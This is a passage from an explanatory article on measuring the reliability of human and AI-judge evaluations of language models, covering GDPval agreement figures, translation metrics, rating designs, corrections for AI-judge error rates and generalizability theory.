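An appendix breaks both figures down by model. Agreement was highest for the less capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues attribute to their work being easier to tell from the professionals' and less likely to win. A low win rate can raise agreement even if the graders don't read the work, as in other comparisons between very unequal competitors. The table shows how often two graders would agree if they chose at random but favoured the professional as often as the real experts did, with ties counted as losses.

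| Model | Win rate against professionals | Agreement from random choices at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% |

For GPT-4o, random choices would produce more agreement than the experts' average over all the models.

The win rates also show that the experts' error rate can't be the same for every model. If their errors are random and independent, agreement of 70.8% means that they get at least 18% of verdicts wrong on average. But a model that never deserved to win would still win whenever an expert made a mistake, so GPT-4o's win rate means that experts got at most 12.5% of the verdicts on it wrong. They must have made mistakes more often on some of the other models.

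These errors probably made the models look better than they were, because nearly every model lost more often than it won. If an error rate of 18% applied to GPT-5, its true win rate would be about 33% instead of 39%. The paper also makes models look closer to parity by counting ties in their favor. Its headline result is that 47.6% of the outputs of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model tested, were as good as or better than the professional's. A model equal to the professionals would score more than 50% on that measure, for example 55% if a tenth of comparisons were ties.

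Other experts then reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of their ratings put GPT-5's work ahead. This doesn't show that GPT-5's score was too low, because the review covered only losses, and some of its wins would also have changed on a second look. If both groups of experts apply the same standard, about as many verdicts should change in each direction. The reversed losses amount to 14% of all GPT-5's comparisons. GPT-5 won 39%, so an equal number of reversed wins would be more than a third of its wins. The 23% is also close to the 24% expected from the average agreement of 70.8%, so it adds little to the agreement figure.

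### What does "within 5% of human agreement" mean?

Patwardhan and colleagues describe the automated grader's agreement with experts as within 5% of the experts' agreement with each other. The difference is about five percentage points. How much it matters depends on how far both figures are above 50%, the agreement that guessing would produce if wins and losses were evenly split.

| Experts agree with each other | Grader agrees with experts | Grader's agreement beyond guessing, as a share of the experts' |
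|---|---|---|
| 85% | 80% | 86% |
| 71% | 66% | 76% |
| 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 55% | 50% | 0% |

If experts agreed only 55% of the time about two very similar models, a coin flip would come within five points of human agreement. A grader that meets this standard on today's models could therefore still meet it on better ones while being useless. A grader can also exceed expert agreement. As with reward models, one that always picked the better work would match a single expert more often than experts match each other, in this case about 82% of the time.

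The gap between the grader and the experts also differs between models. It was widest for capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues suspect that the grader, itself an OpenAI model, favours outputs like its own. A shortage of clear differences between outputs can't fully explain this, because Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the professionals, yet the grader matched the experts better on models from other companies. Using this grader to compare OpenAI's models with others would therefore introduce an error that more tasks could not remove.

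By late 2026, developers were still using GDPval's tasks, but not always its original grading method. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) report in *MKA*, a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks that depend on images, that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 88.1% on GDPval. An AI judge awarded this score by checking the work against criteria that experts had written. It isn't a win rate against professionals, so it can't be compared with Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6%.

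MKA also uses such lists for its own tasks, and they increase agreement. Three experts agreed with each other on 99.8% of criteria, compared with 70.8% for GDPval by the same measure, and the AI judge agreed with them on 96.2%. Most criteria concern something definite, such as whether a total is correct. When agreement is that high, it can't vary much between models. The drawback is that the experts no longer say which piece of work they would rather receive.

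Even a small error rate matters when models' scores are close. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3% on MKA and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.9%. The judge wrongly passed about 7% of the criteria that experts failed. If one model's presentation raised that rate to 14%, its score would rise by about two points, more than the 1.4-point gap between the two models. Singh and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the judge to avoid favouring Gemini. They see no sign that it favoured its own family, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last, but the judge could have raised Astra's score without changing its rank.

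### One bad system can make a metric look good

Translation research offers a cleaner test of how much agreement depends on the models being compared, because researchers can remove systems from a finished evaluation without changing any scores. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) did this with the 2019 WMT data in *Tangled up in BLEU*. They measured the correlation between human ratings of each system and the scores from automatic metrics, then removed systems whose human ratings were far from the rest. The metrics included BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, and YiSi-2, which compares the translation directly with the original text.

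| Translation | Metric | Correlation with all systems | Correlation without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English to German | YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English to Kazakh | BLEU | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Gujarati to English | BLEU | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati to English | YiSi-2 | −0.57 | 0.82 |

For English to German, removing two of the 22 systems eliminated YiSi-2's apparent agreement with people. The metric's scores distinguished very bad translations from the rest but were no use for ranking the other 20 systems. For Gujarati, removing the outlier increased agreement because the metrics had overrated it. A high correlation between an AI judge and human raters could also depend on one very bad model, so a developer should check whether the correlation stays high without the worst model.

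The WMT organisers had worried that metrics were failing specifically on the best systems. Mathur and colleagues tested this by calculating the correlation between metric scores and human ratings within groups of four or eight neighbouring systems, from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The correlations were unstable in small groups, but they didn't consistently fall as quality rose. The more likely problem was that neighbouring systems were too similar to rank. When people can't detect a significant difference between any of the systems in a group, the correlation is mostly due to chance.

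The same difficulty affected decisions about pairs of systems. When BLEU showed a statistically significant difference of up to three points between two systems, people found no significant difference in more than half of cases. Researchers often published improvements of one or two points. Consulting several metrics would not have solved this, since over half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all four of the other metrics tested.

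According to *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), newer metrics based on language models were the best at ranking systems in the 2025 WMT evaluation, but simpler similarity measures did better on individual segments of text. WMT said it might leave obviously bad systems out of the human evaluation in its 2026 campaign. This would save money, but it could also lower the correlations between metrics and human ratings, and readers comparing the results with earlier years might wrongly conclude that the metrics had got worse.

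### The best rating method depends on the pair

How raters judge outputs can matter as much as which outputs they judge. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) compared the chatbot BlenderBot with three variants: one with no minimum response length, one that was much smaller, and one that had not been fine-tuned on conversations. The table shows how often BlenderBot won when crowdworkers chose between two chatbots, and when the researchers compared separate ratings of each.

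| Difference between the chatbots | Pairs of responses, judged during a chat | Pairs of whole conversations | Single responses | Single whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Model size | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

No single method was best at separating every pair of chatbots. Smith and colleagues suggest that responses from the chatbot without fine-tuning often made little sense in context, and that this was obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation. The turn-by-turn method's 93% is partly due to its scoring, which awarded each conversation to the chatbot that won more turns. Counting turns individually gives 82%, which is still higher than the other methods' results.

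Smith and colleagues expected BlenderBot to be better and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a more sensitive method. This is reasonable when the models differ in fine-tuning but questionable when they differ in response length. Seeing two responses together makes it easier to notice that one is longer, and raters may prefer longer responses whether or not they are more useful. A method that strengthened this bias would look more sensitive, so choosing the method that shows the widest gap between models could mean choosing it for its bias.

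In translation, showing evaluators several outputs at once seems to reduce disagreement. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators mark errors in English-to-Japanese translations and score them from 0 to 100. When they saw three translations on a screen instead of one, the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 20 points to 17, and the time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54. With two or four translations, the difference was 19 points, so the exact number shown may matter less than those results suggest.

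The ranking also changed. A human translation came fifth of ten when translators saw one version at a time and third when they saw three. Translators also scored a translation very slightly lower when a stronger one was on the same screen. A model's score therefore depends partly on its competitors, so organisers should vary which models appear together.

### Designing a fairer comparison

When the goal is to compare two models, comparing them directly is safer than comparing each with a baseline. Random errors can reverse the ranking in baseline comparisons, as they did when Model B fell behind a worse model. In a direct comparison, they can still pull the result towards 50%, but they can't reverse it.

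Researchers should also have two people judge some of the same outputs for every pair of models and report agreement for each pair. In Meta's ratings of Llama 2, agreement varied widely with the models being compared. The agreement figures need a confidence interval, especially if researchers use them to correct win rates. With 200 double-rated comparisons, observed agreement of 58% has a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 65%. Correcting Model B's 58% win rate across that range gives anything from 65% to an impossible 102%. In such cases, it's better to report the uncorrected win rate and say that the pair is hard to judge.

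Raters don't have to guess if they can declare a tie. Suppose that one model's output is better on 36% of prompts, worse on 24% and equally good on the rest. If raters must choose, the model wins about 56% of the time. If they can declare a tie, and a tie counts as half a win, the average is still 56%, but the researcher needs about 40% fewer comparisons for the same precision. This assumes that raters recognise ties reliably. A 2025 translation study, summarised in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found that raters do this better when they mark errors in both translations side by side. Researchers should publish wins, ties and losses separately, because the combined rate of wins and ties for two equally good models depends on how often they tie.

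Closely matched models need more ratings to rank than models that are far apart. In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) used data from 37 WMT evaluations to simulate giving more ratings to systems near the top of the current ranking, instead of rating every system equally often. On a measure that gives the top places more weight, the average correlation with the full ranking rose from 0.924 to 0.951 for the same number of ratings, but the order of the weaker systems became less certain. WMT adopted this approach for its 2026 human evaluation.

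New prompts are usually a better use of extra ratings than repeated ratings of the same prompts. If 300 prompts are each rated once, Model B's expected win rate is 58%, which is 2.8 standard errors above 50%. If the same 300 ratings are used to get a majority verdict from three raters on each of 100 prompts, the expected win rate is 61%, which is closer to the true 70% but only 2.3 standard errors above 50%. Repeated ratings are the only option when a benchmark has few prompts.

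Researchers can also let the amount of error differ between systems. For two systems with average scores $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$, Zouhar and colleagues estimate the probability that the current order is right as

$$\Phi\left(\frac{|\mu_a - \mu_b|}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2/n_a + \sigma_b^2/n_b}}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a system's scores, $n$ is its number of ratings, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The next rating goes to the system where it would most increase confidence in the ranking. If one system's scores have a standard deviation of 10 and another's 30, the second should receive three-quarters of the ratings. An equal split would need 25% more ratings for the same precision.

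Zouhar and colleagues found that standard deviations differ between systems, but in their simulations this method did no better (0.950) than favouring the top of the ranking. The standard deviation also combines rater error with real variation in a system's quality, so separating the two still requires some repeated ratings. Because the formula treats every error as random, a consistent preference for one system's style would make the wrong order look more certain.

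Concentrating on the best systems also means that raters see better outputs as the evaluation goes on. Zouhar and colleagues warn that raters may then become stricter without noticing, so organisers should keep mixing in outputs from the start of the evaluation until it ends.

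## Can a reliability figure from one system be used for another?

A reliability figure from one system holds for another only if the two systems' outputs vary in quality by about the same amount and evaluators make about the same errors on both. Developers can easily check the spread of scores. To check the errors, they must collect labels for the new system's outputs, and the few studies that have done this often found different error rates for different models.

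### Reliability belongs to a set of scores

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed. A questionnaire's reliability depends on who answers it, though people often treat it as a fixed property. A depression questionnaire might have a reliability of 0.9 in the general public and 0.6 among severely depressed patients, because the patients differ less from each other. In 1998, the psychologist Tammi Vacha-Haase proposed a way to study this variation, called *reliability generalization*. A researcher collects the reliability figures that different studies report for one test, then works out the typical figure, how much the figures vary, and which features of the studies predict the variation.

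In many studies, researchers cited a reliability figure from the test manual or an earlier study instead of reporting one from their own data. In 2000, Vacha-Haase and two colleagues called this practice *reliability induction*. They argued that it is justified only when the new sample resembles the original in composition and in how much its scores vary.

A developer also borrows a reliability figure by citing last year's kappa for this year's model, or by treating the 71% agreement between GDPval's experts as the human ceiling for models those experts never graded. Researchers borrow figures between languages too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026), a survey of 33 papers, warns that researchers trust AI judges across many languages after checking them against people in only a few.

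### Adjusting for a different spread

If only the spread in quality has changed, the developer can calculate the new reliability. Reliability $\rho$ is the share of score variance that comes from real differences, so the noise variance is $(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the observed variance of one rater's scores. If the noise stays the same, then

$$\rho_{\text{new}} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{old}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}}\,(1 - \rho_{\text{old}})$$

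If the old reliability is 0.80 and the observed variance halves, the new reliability is 1 − 2 × 0.20 = 0.60. This calculation needs only one rating per new output, but it is imprecise when the sample is small. With 100 new ratings, the 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.70, even if the old figures are exact.

The adjustment fails if the new outputs change the rater noise. In the table, the old outputs had an observed variance of 5 and a reliability of 0.80, so the noise variance was 1. The new outputs have an observed variance of 2.5.

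| Noise variance on the new outputs | True reliability | Reliability from the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Noise might double if the new policy writes much longer answers, or halve if most scores are now close to the top of the scale, where raters have less room to differ. The observed variance is the same in all three rows, so single ratings can't distinguish them. The only warning sign is a negative result, which occurs when the old noise variance is larger than the total variance of the new scores.

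To check, the developer can have two raters score 100 of the new outputs. Half the variance of the difference between their scores estimates the noise variance to within about 30%, which is enough to tell the rows apart. The square root of the noise variance is the *standard error of measurement*, the typical size of a rater's error in points. *Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) criticises researchers who call a test precise because its reliability is above 0.80 or 0.90 without looking at this error. The standard error is a better figure than reliability to carry over to a new policy, since a change in spread doesn't affect it.

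### Correcting an AI judge's scores

Developers also borrow error rates for AI judges. When a judge passes or fails answers, its *sensitivity* $q_1$ is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity* $q_0$ is the share of wrong answers that it fails. If a policy's true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge passes a share

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the standard correction:

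$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator, known as Youden's $J$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend the correction for AI judges. They show that it still works when the new model is right more or less often than the one used for calibration, whereas several alternatives become biased. This would let a developer label one set of answers and reuse the judge's error rates for every later model, provided those rates stay the same, as the proof assumes.

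Suppose a developer calibrates a judge at 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. A new policy then makes more convincing errors, which lower the judge's specificity to 70%.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Answers the judge passes | 58% | 66% |
| Estimate using the old error rates | 60% | 70% |

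The policies are equally accurate, but the new one appears ten points better. Its raw score was only six points too high, so the correction made the estimate worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives a general formula for this error:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\theta\,\Delta q_1 - (1-\theta)\,\Delta q_0}{J_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $\Delta q_1$ and $\Delta q_0$ are the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the old policy to the new one. In the example, the bias is 0.4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.10. The bias is larger for a poor judge because its $J$ is small.

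A judge can become more lenient from one model to another without any change in $J$, so Fiedler's suggested check of whether $J$ differs between models can miss the shift. If sensitivity rises by ten points and specificity falls by ten, $J$ stays the same but the bias is $0.1/J$, or 12.5 points when $J$ is 0.8. Developers should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

Researchers sometimes acknowledge that they assume constant error rates but don't test the assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of items from peer reviews to correct a classifier's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. It lists the assumption that error rates were constant across all those pairs as a limitation.

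### Do a judge's error rates carry over between models?

Lee and colleagues tested their correction on six models from Chatbot Arena, but they calibrated the judge on comparisons involving the model they were assessing. The results therefore don't show whether the judge's error rates on one model apply to another.

Fiedler tested this by having two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer the same multiple-choice questions. AI judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. The last two columns use the same total number of labels.

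| Subject | True lead | Raw judge scores | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Using labels from both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | +4.4 |

The borrowed correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in every subject, and the same was true with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B. When two models share error rates, the correction divides the raw difference between them by $J$, so it can enlarge a difference but can't reverse one with the wrong sign.

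In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma's. The second judge had almost the same gap, so something in Gemma's answers probably caused it. Gemma may have reached right answers through incomplete reasoning, which the judges were instructed to fail. In engineering, the judge's specificity was 64% for Gemma and 80% for Qwen, but its sensitivity was slightly higher for Gemma, which left the gap in $J$ within sampling error. Fiedler's check on $J$ would therefore not have flagged the difference in specificity.

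The last column of the table uses a method called PPI++, which averages the human labels for some of a model's own answers, then adjusts that average using the judge's scores on the rest. PPI++ was the most dependable method overall, although it exaggerated Gemma's lead in biology. These are severe tests because hiding the final answer made judging harder and some judges were close to guessing.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested more capable judges. Four chatbots answered the same 1,124 questions, and experts and AI judges each labelled the answers as aligned or misaligned with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The paper reports the judges' F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms, separately for each chatbot. With detailed instructions, GPT-4o-mini's scores as a judge ranged only from 0.88 to 0.91, so it seems to work about equally well on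 all four.

However, the judge's error rates differ much more than its F1 scores. The published F1 scores and label counts are enough to calculate these rates. The last column shows the result of the standard correction, using the judge's average error rates.

| Chatbot | F1 | Misaligned answers the judge caught | Aligned answers it wrongly flagged | Misaligned, according to experts | Misaligned, according to the judge | Judge's figure after correction |
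|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.893 | 88% | 12% | 13.3% | 21.9% | 13.7% |
| Grok | 0.906 | 90% | 8% | 48.1% | 47.5% | 46.2% |
| Gemini | 0.884 | 94% | 16% | 42.4% | 48.6% | 47.7% |
| Fanar | 0.897 | 77% | 7% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 12.7% |

The judge was stricter with Gemini and more lenient with Fanar, a chatbot from Qatar, than sampling error would explain. The experts found Grok worse than Gemini and Fanar worse than ChatGPT, but the judge ranked both pairs the other way around. The correction removed most of the error for ChatGPT, but it fixed neither ranking and made Fanar's figure much less accurate. The average error fell only from 4.1 points to 3.7.

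Part of the variation may come from the two experts, who wrote the questions and divided the labelling between them. They agreed on 82% of a sample of 270 answers. The figures also leave out answers that the experts called partially aligned, which were 27% of Fanar's but at most 16% of any other chatbot's. Even so, this is direct evidence that a judge's error rates can depend on the chatbot being judged, even when the questions and instructions stay the same.

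Fanar was also one of the judges, and its F1 score fell from 0.91 on ChatGPT's answers to 0.72 on Grok's. Raad and colleagues attribute this to its safety filter, which blocked it from judging many of the misaligned answers. But Fanar also passed most of the misaligned answers it did judge, so it could score well only on a chatbot that gave few misaligned answers.

Calibration carried over better in another experiment. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a rule for converting a judge's scores into reference labels, using one policy's responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. They then tested whether the average difference between the labels and the converted scores was zero for each of four other policies. The rule passed this test for a near-copy of the original policy, a premium model and a policy with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful policy, the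 converted scores were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The reference labels came from GPT-5 rather than from people, so any errors that GPT-5 shared with the judge would not have shown up. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out, giving an average of zero. Landesberg and Narayan suggest comparing labels and scores within each tenth of the score range, which would reveal some of the errors that cancel out overall.

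They also recommend including response length in the conversion rule, because judges often favour longer answers. If length is the only reason that a judge treats two policies differently, the calibration can then carry over from one policy to the other. This approach can't correct for features that nobody has thought to measure, such as a new way of making weak evidence sound strong.

Developers who label some of each new policy's outputs may not need the judge. Lee and colleagues found that on Chatbot Arena, none of seven judges gave a more precise estimate, after correction, than the same number of human labels used directly. On an easier benchmark, a judge did. The judge may still be worth using if a small labelled sample shows that its error rates haven't changed much, or if developers combine its scores with the new labels, as PPI++ does.

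### Changes of task, raters or judge

Some studies vary something other than the policy, though they seem to test transfer between policies. Their results are a good reason not to reuse a reliability figure for another system, but they provide little evidence of how much agreement depends on the policy.

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 AI judges with human ratings on 20 datasets. All the judges agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues see this as a sign that the judges favour machine-written text. But the human and machine texts came from different datasets with different tasks and raters, which could also explain the gap.

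Two datasets in the study come closer to isolating the effect of the outputs. In both, judges decided which of two outputs followed an instruction better, but in one dataset the worse output often looked better. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.84 on the ordinary pairs and 0.58 on the misleading ones, while Mixtral 8x22B's fell from 0.72 to 0.20. The instructions differed too, but one would expect similar drops if a new policy produced more persuasive mistakes.

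Agreement also changes with the task. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges on three benchmarks. GPT-4o's kappa was 0.45 on MT-Bench, 0.31 on JudgeBench and 0.75 on RewardBench. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). The judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so small sampling errors could move a judge several places. MT-Bench's answer key also records people's preferences, while JudgeBench's records which answer is correct, so a judge that is good at one may not be good at the other.

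The choice of raters can matter even more. An AI judge's scores for one set of news summaries matched experts' ratings fairly well but had almost no correlation with crowdworkers' ratings. Narayanan rules out noise in the crowdworkers' ratings as the explanation. The average of the five crowdworkers' ratings had a reliability of about 0.83, as high as that of the three experts on some qualities. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did.

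The crowdworkers rated consistently, but their ratings did not reflect the quality of the summarisation systems. The system that wrote a summary accounted for 18% to 34% of the variation in the experts' ratings, but only about 1% of the variation in the crowdworkers', which is no more than chance would produce. The source article accounted for much more of the variation in the crowdworkers' ratings. Their high reliability would therefore have misled a developer who took it as evidence that their ratings could be used to compare systems. Expertise may not be the only cause of the difference between the panels, because the experts, unlike the crowdworkers, could see each other's scores before a second round of rating.

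Bavaresco and colleagues found the opposite, that AI judges agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Their comparison again involved different datasets, but because the results conflict, a developer can't predict from the raters' expertise alone how well a judge will match them.

Replacing the judge can also make an old reliability figure useless. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) kept the outputs fixed and changed only the judge. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 to the 32-billion-parameter version raised accuracy from 46% to 68% on one dataset but left it at about 77% on another. Four successive releases of MiniMax M2 showed no reliable improvement from one to the next. A newer version of a judge therefore needs its own check, even if the developer calls it an upgrade.

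### A study that would settle the question

A direct test would keep the raters, instructions and prompts the same and change only the policy. It would work as follows:

1. Sample an output from each of several policies for the same 200 prompts. To study policy drift, the policies should be successive versions of one model.
2. Have the same three raters score every output, in random order and without knowing which policy wrote it.
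3. Have them score a fifth of the outputs again after a few weeks.
4. Include some outputs from every policy whose correctness is already known.
5. Analyse each policy's scores separately.

Generalizability theory provides the analysis. Brennan (1992), in *Generalizability Theory*, explains that classical test theory puts every kind of error into one undivided term, whereas generalizability theory separates the sources. For one policy, the score that rater $r$ gives output $o$ on occasion $k$ is

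$$X_{ork} = \mu + a_o + b_r + c_{or} + e_{ork}$$

The term $a_o$ is how good the raters as a group consider the output, $b_r$ is the rater's general strictness, $c_{or}$ is the rater's particular liking for that output, and $e_{ork}$ is a slip that would not recur on another occasion. Having several raters score every output separates the first two terms from the rest. The repeated ratings then separate lasting differences in taste from slips. If $n$ raters each score an output once, the reliability of the resulting ranking is

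$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + (\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_e^2)/n}$$

The table gives invented results for an old policy and two possible replacements.

| Variance due to | Old policy | Replacement with similar outputs | Replacement that is harder to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between outputs | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Differences in taste | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Slips | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reliability of one rater's ranking | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
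| Reliability predicted from the old policy | – | 0.50 | 0.88 |

Both replacements have a reliability of 0.50, for different reasons. The range adjustment predicts the new reliability correctly when the outputs are only more similar. When they are harder to judge, it wrongly predicts an increase because it counts the extra noise as real variety. If the separate variances show that taste is the main cause of disagreement, adding raters or clarifying the instructions might help, but asking the same person to rate an output again won't help much.

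With four policies, the study would need 2,400 ratings plus 480 repeats. If errors are roughly normal, it would have an 80% chance of detecting that one policy's noise variance is about a third larger than another's. With only 50 prompts, the variance would have to be about three-quarters larger for the study to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

Each policy needs its own analysis, because pooling them would count the differences between policies as part of the spread, and the single result would describe none of them. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) similarly estimated variances separately for a group of two human raters and a group of seven AI raters scoring the same essays. Comparing policies would require the same kind of analysis, with the outputs grouped by policy instead of the ratings grouped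 by type of rater.

The outputs with known answers are needed because the analysis counts errors that every rater makes as real differences between outputs, as it did in Kishore's simulation. For pass/fail ratings, the known answers can also be used to calculate sensitivity and specificity for each policy.

### What a report should state

A reader needs enough information to judge whether a published figure applies to a different model. At a minimum, a report should give:

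- the exact model and sampling temperature that produced the outputs, the prompts, and who or what judged them
- the agreement or reliability for each model separately, with a confidence interval and the number of outputs that more than one evaluator judged
- the variance of the scores and the standard error of measurement in points, or the share of outputs that failed if the ratings are pass/fail
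- for an AI judge, its version and its sensitivity and specificity on each model's outputs, along with the number of human labels behind them
- both the raw and corrected scores, if the researchers corrected them

Fiedler's checklist includes several of these items, as well as whether researchers used the same calibration for more than one model. Yang and colleagues also recommend reporting how often a judge's verdict changes when the order of the answers is swapped, and how many of its replies the software couldn't read. If a figure comes from an earlier model, researchers should name that model and state whether anyone has rated the new model's outputs twice.
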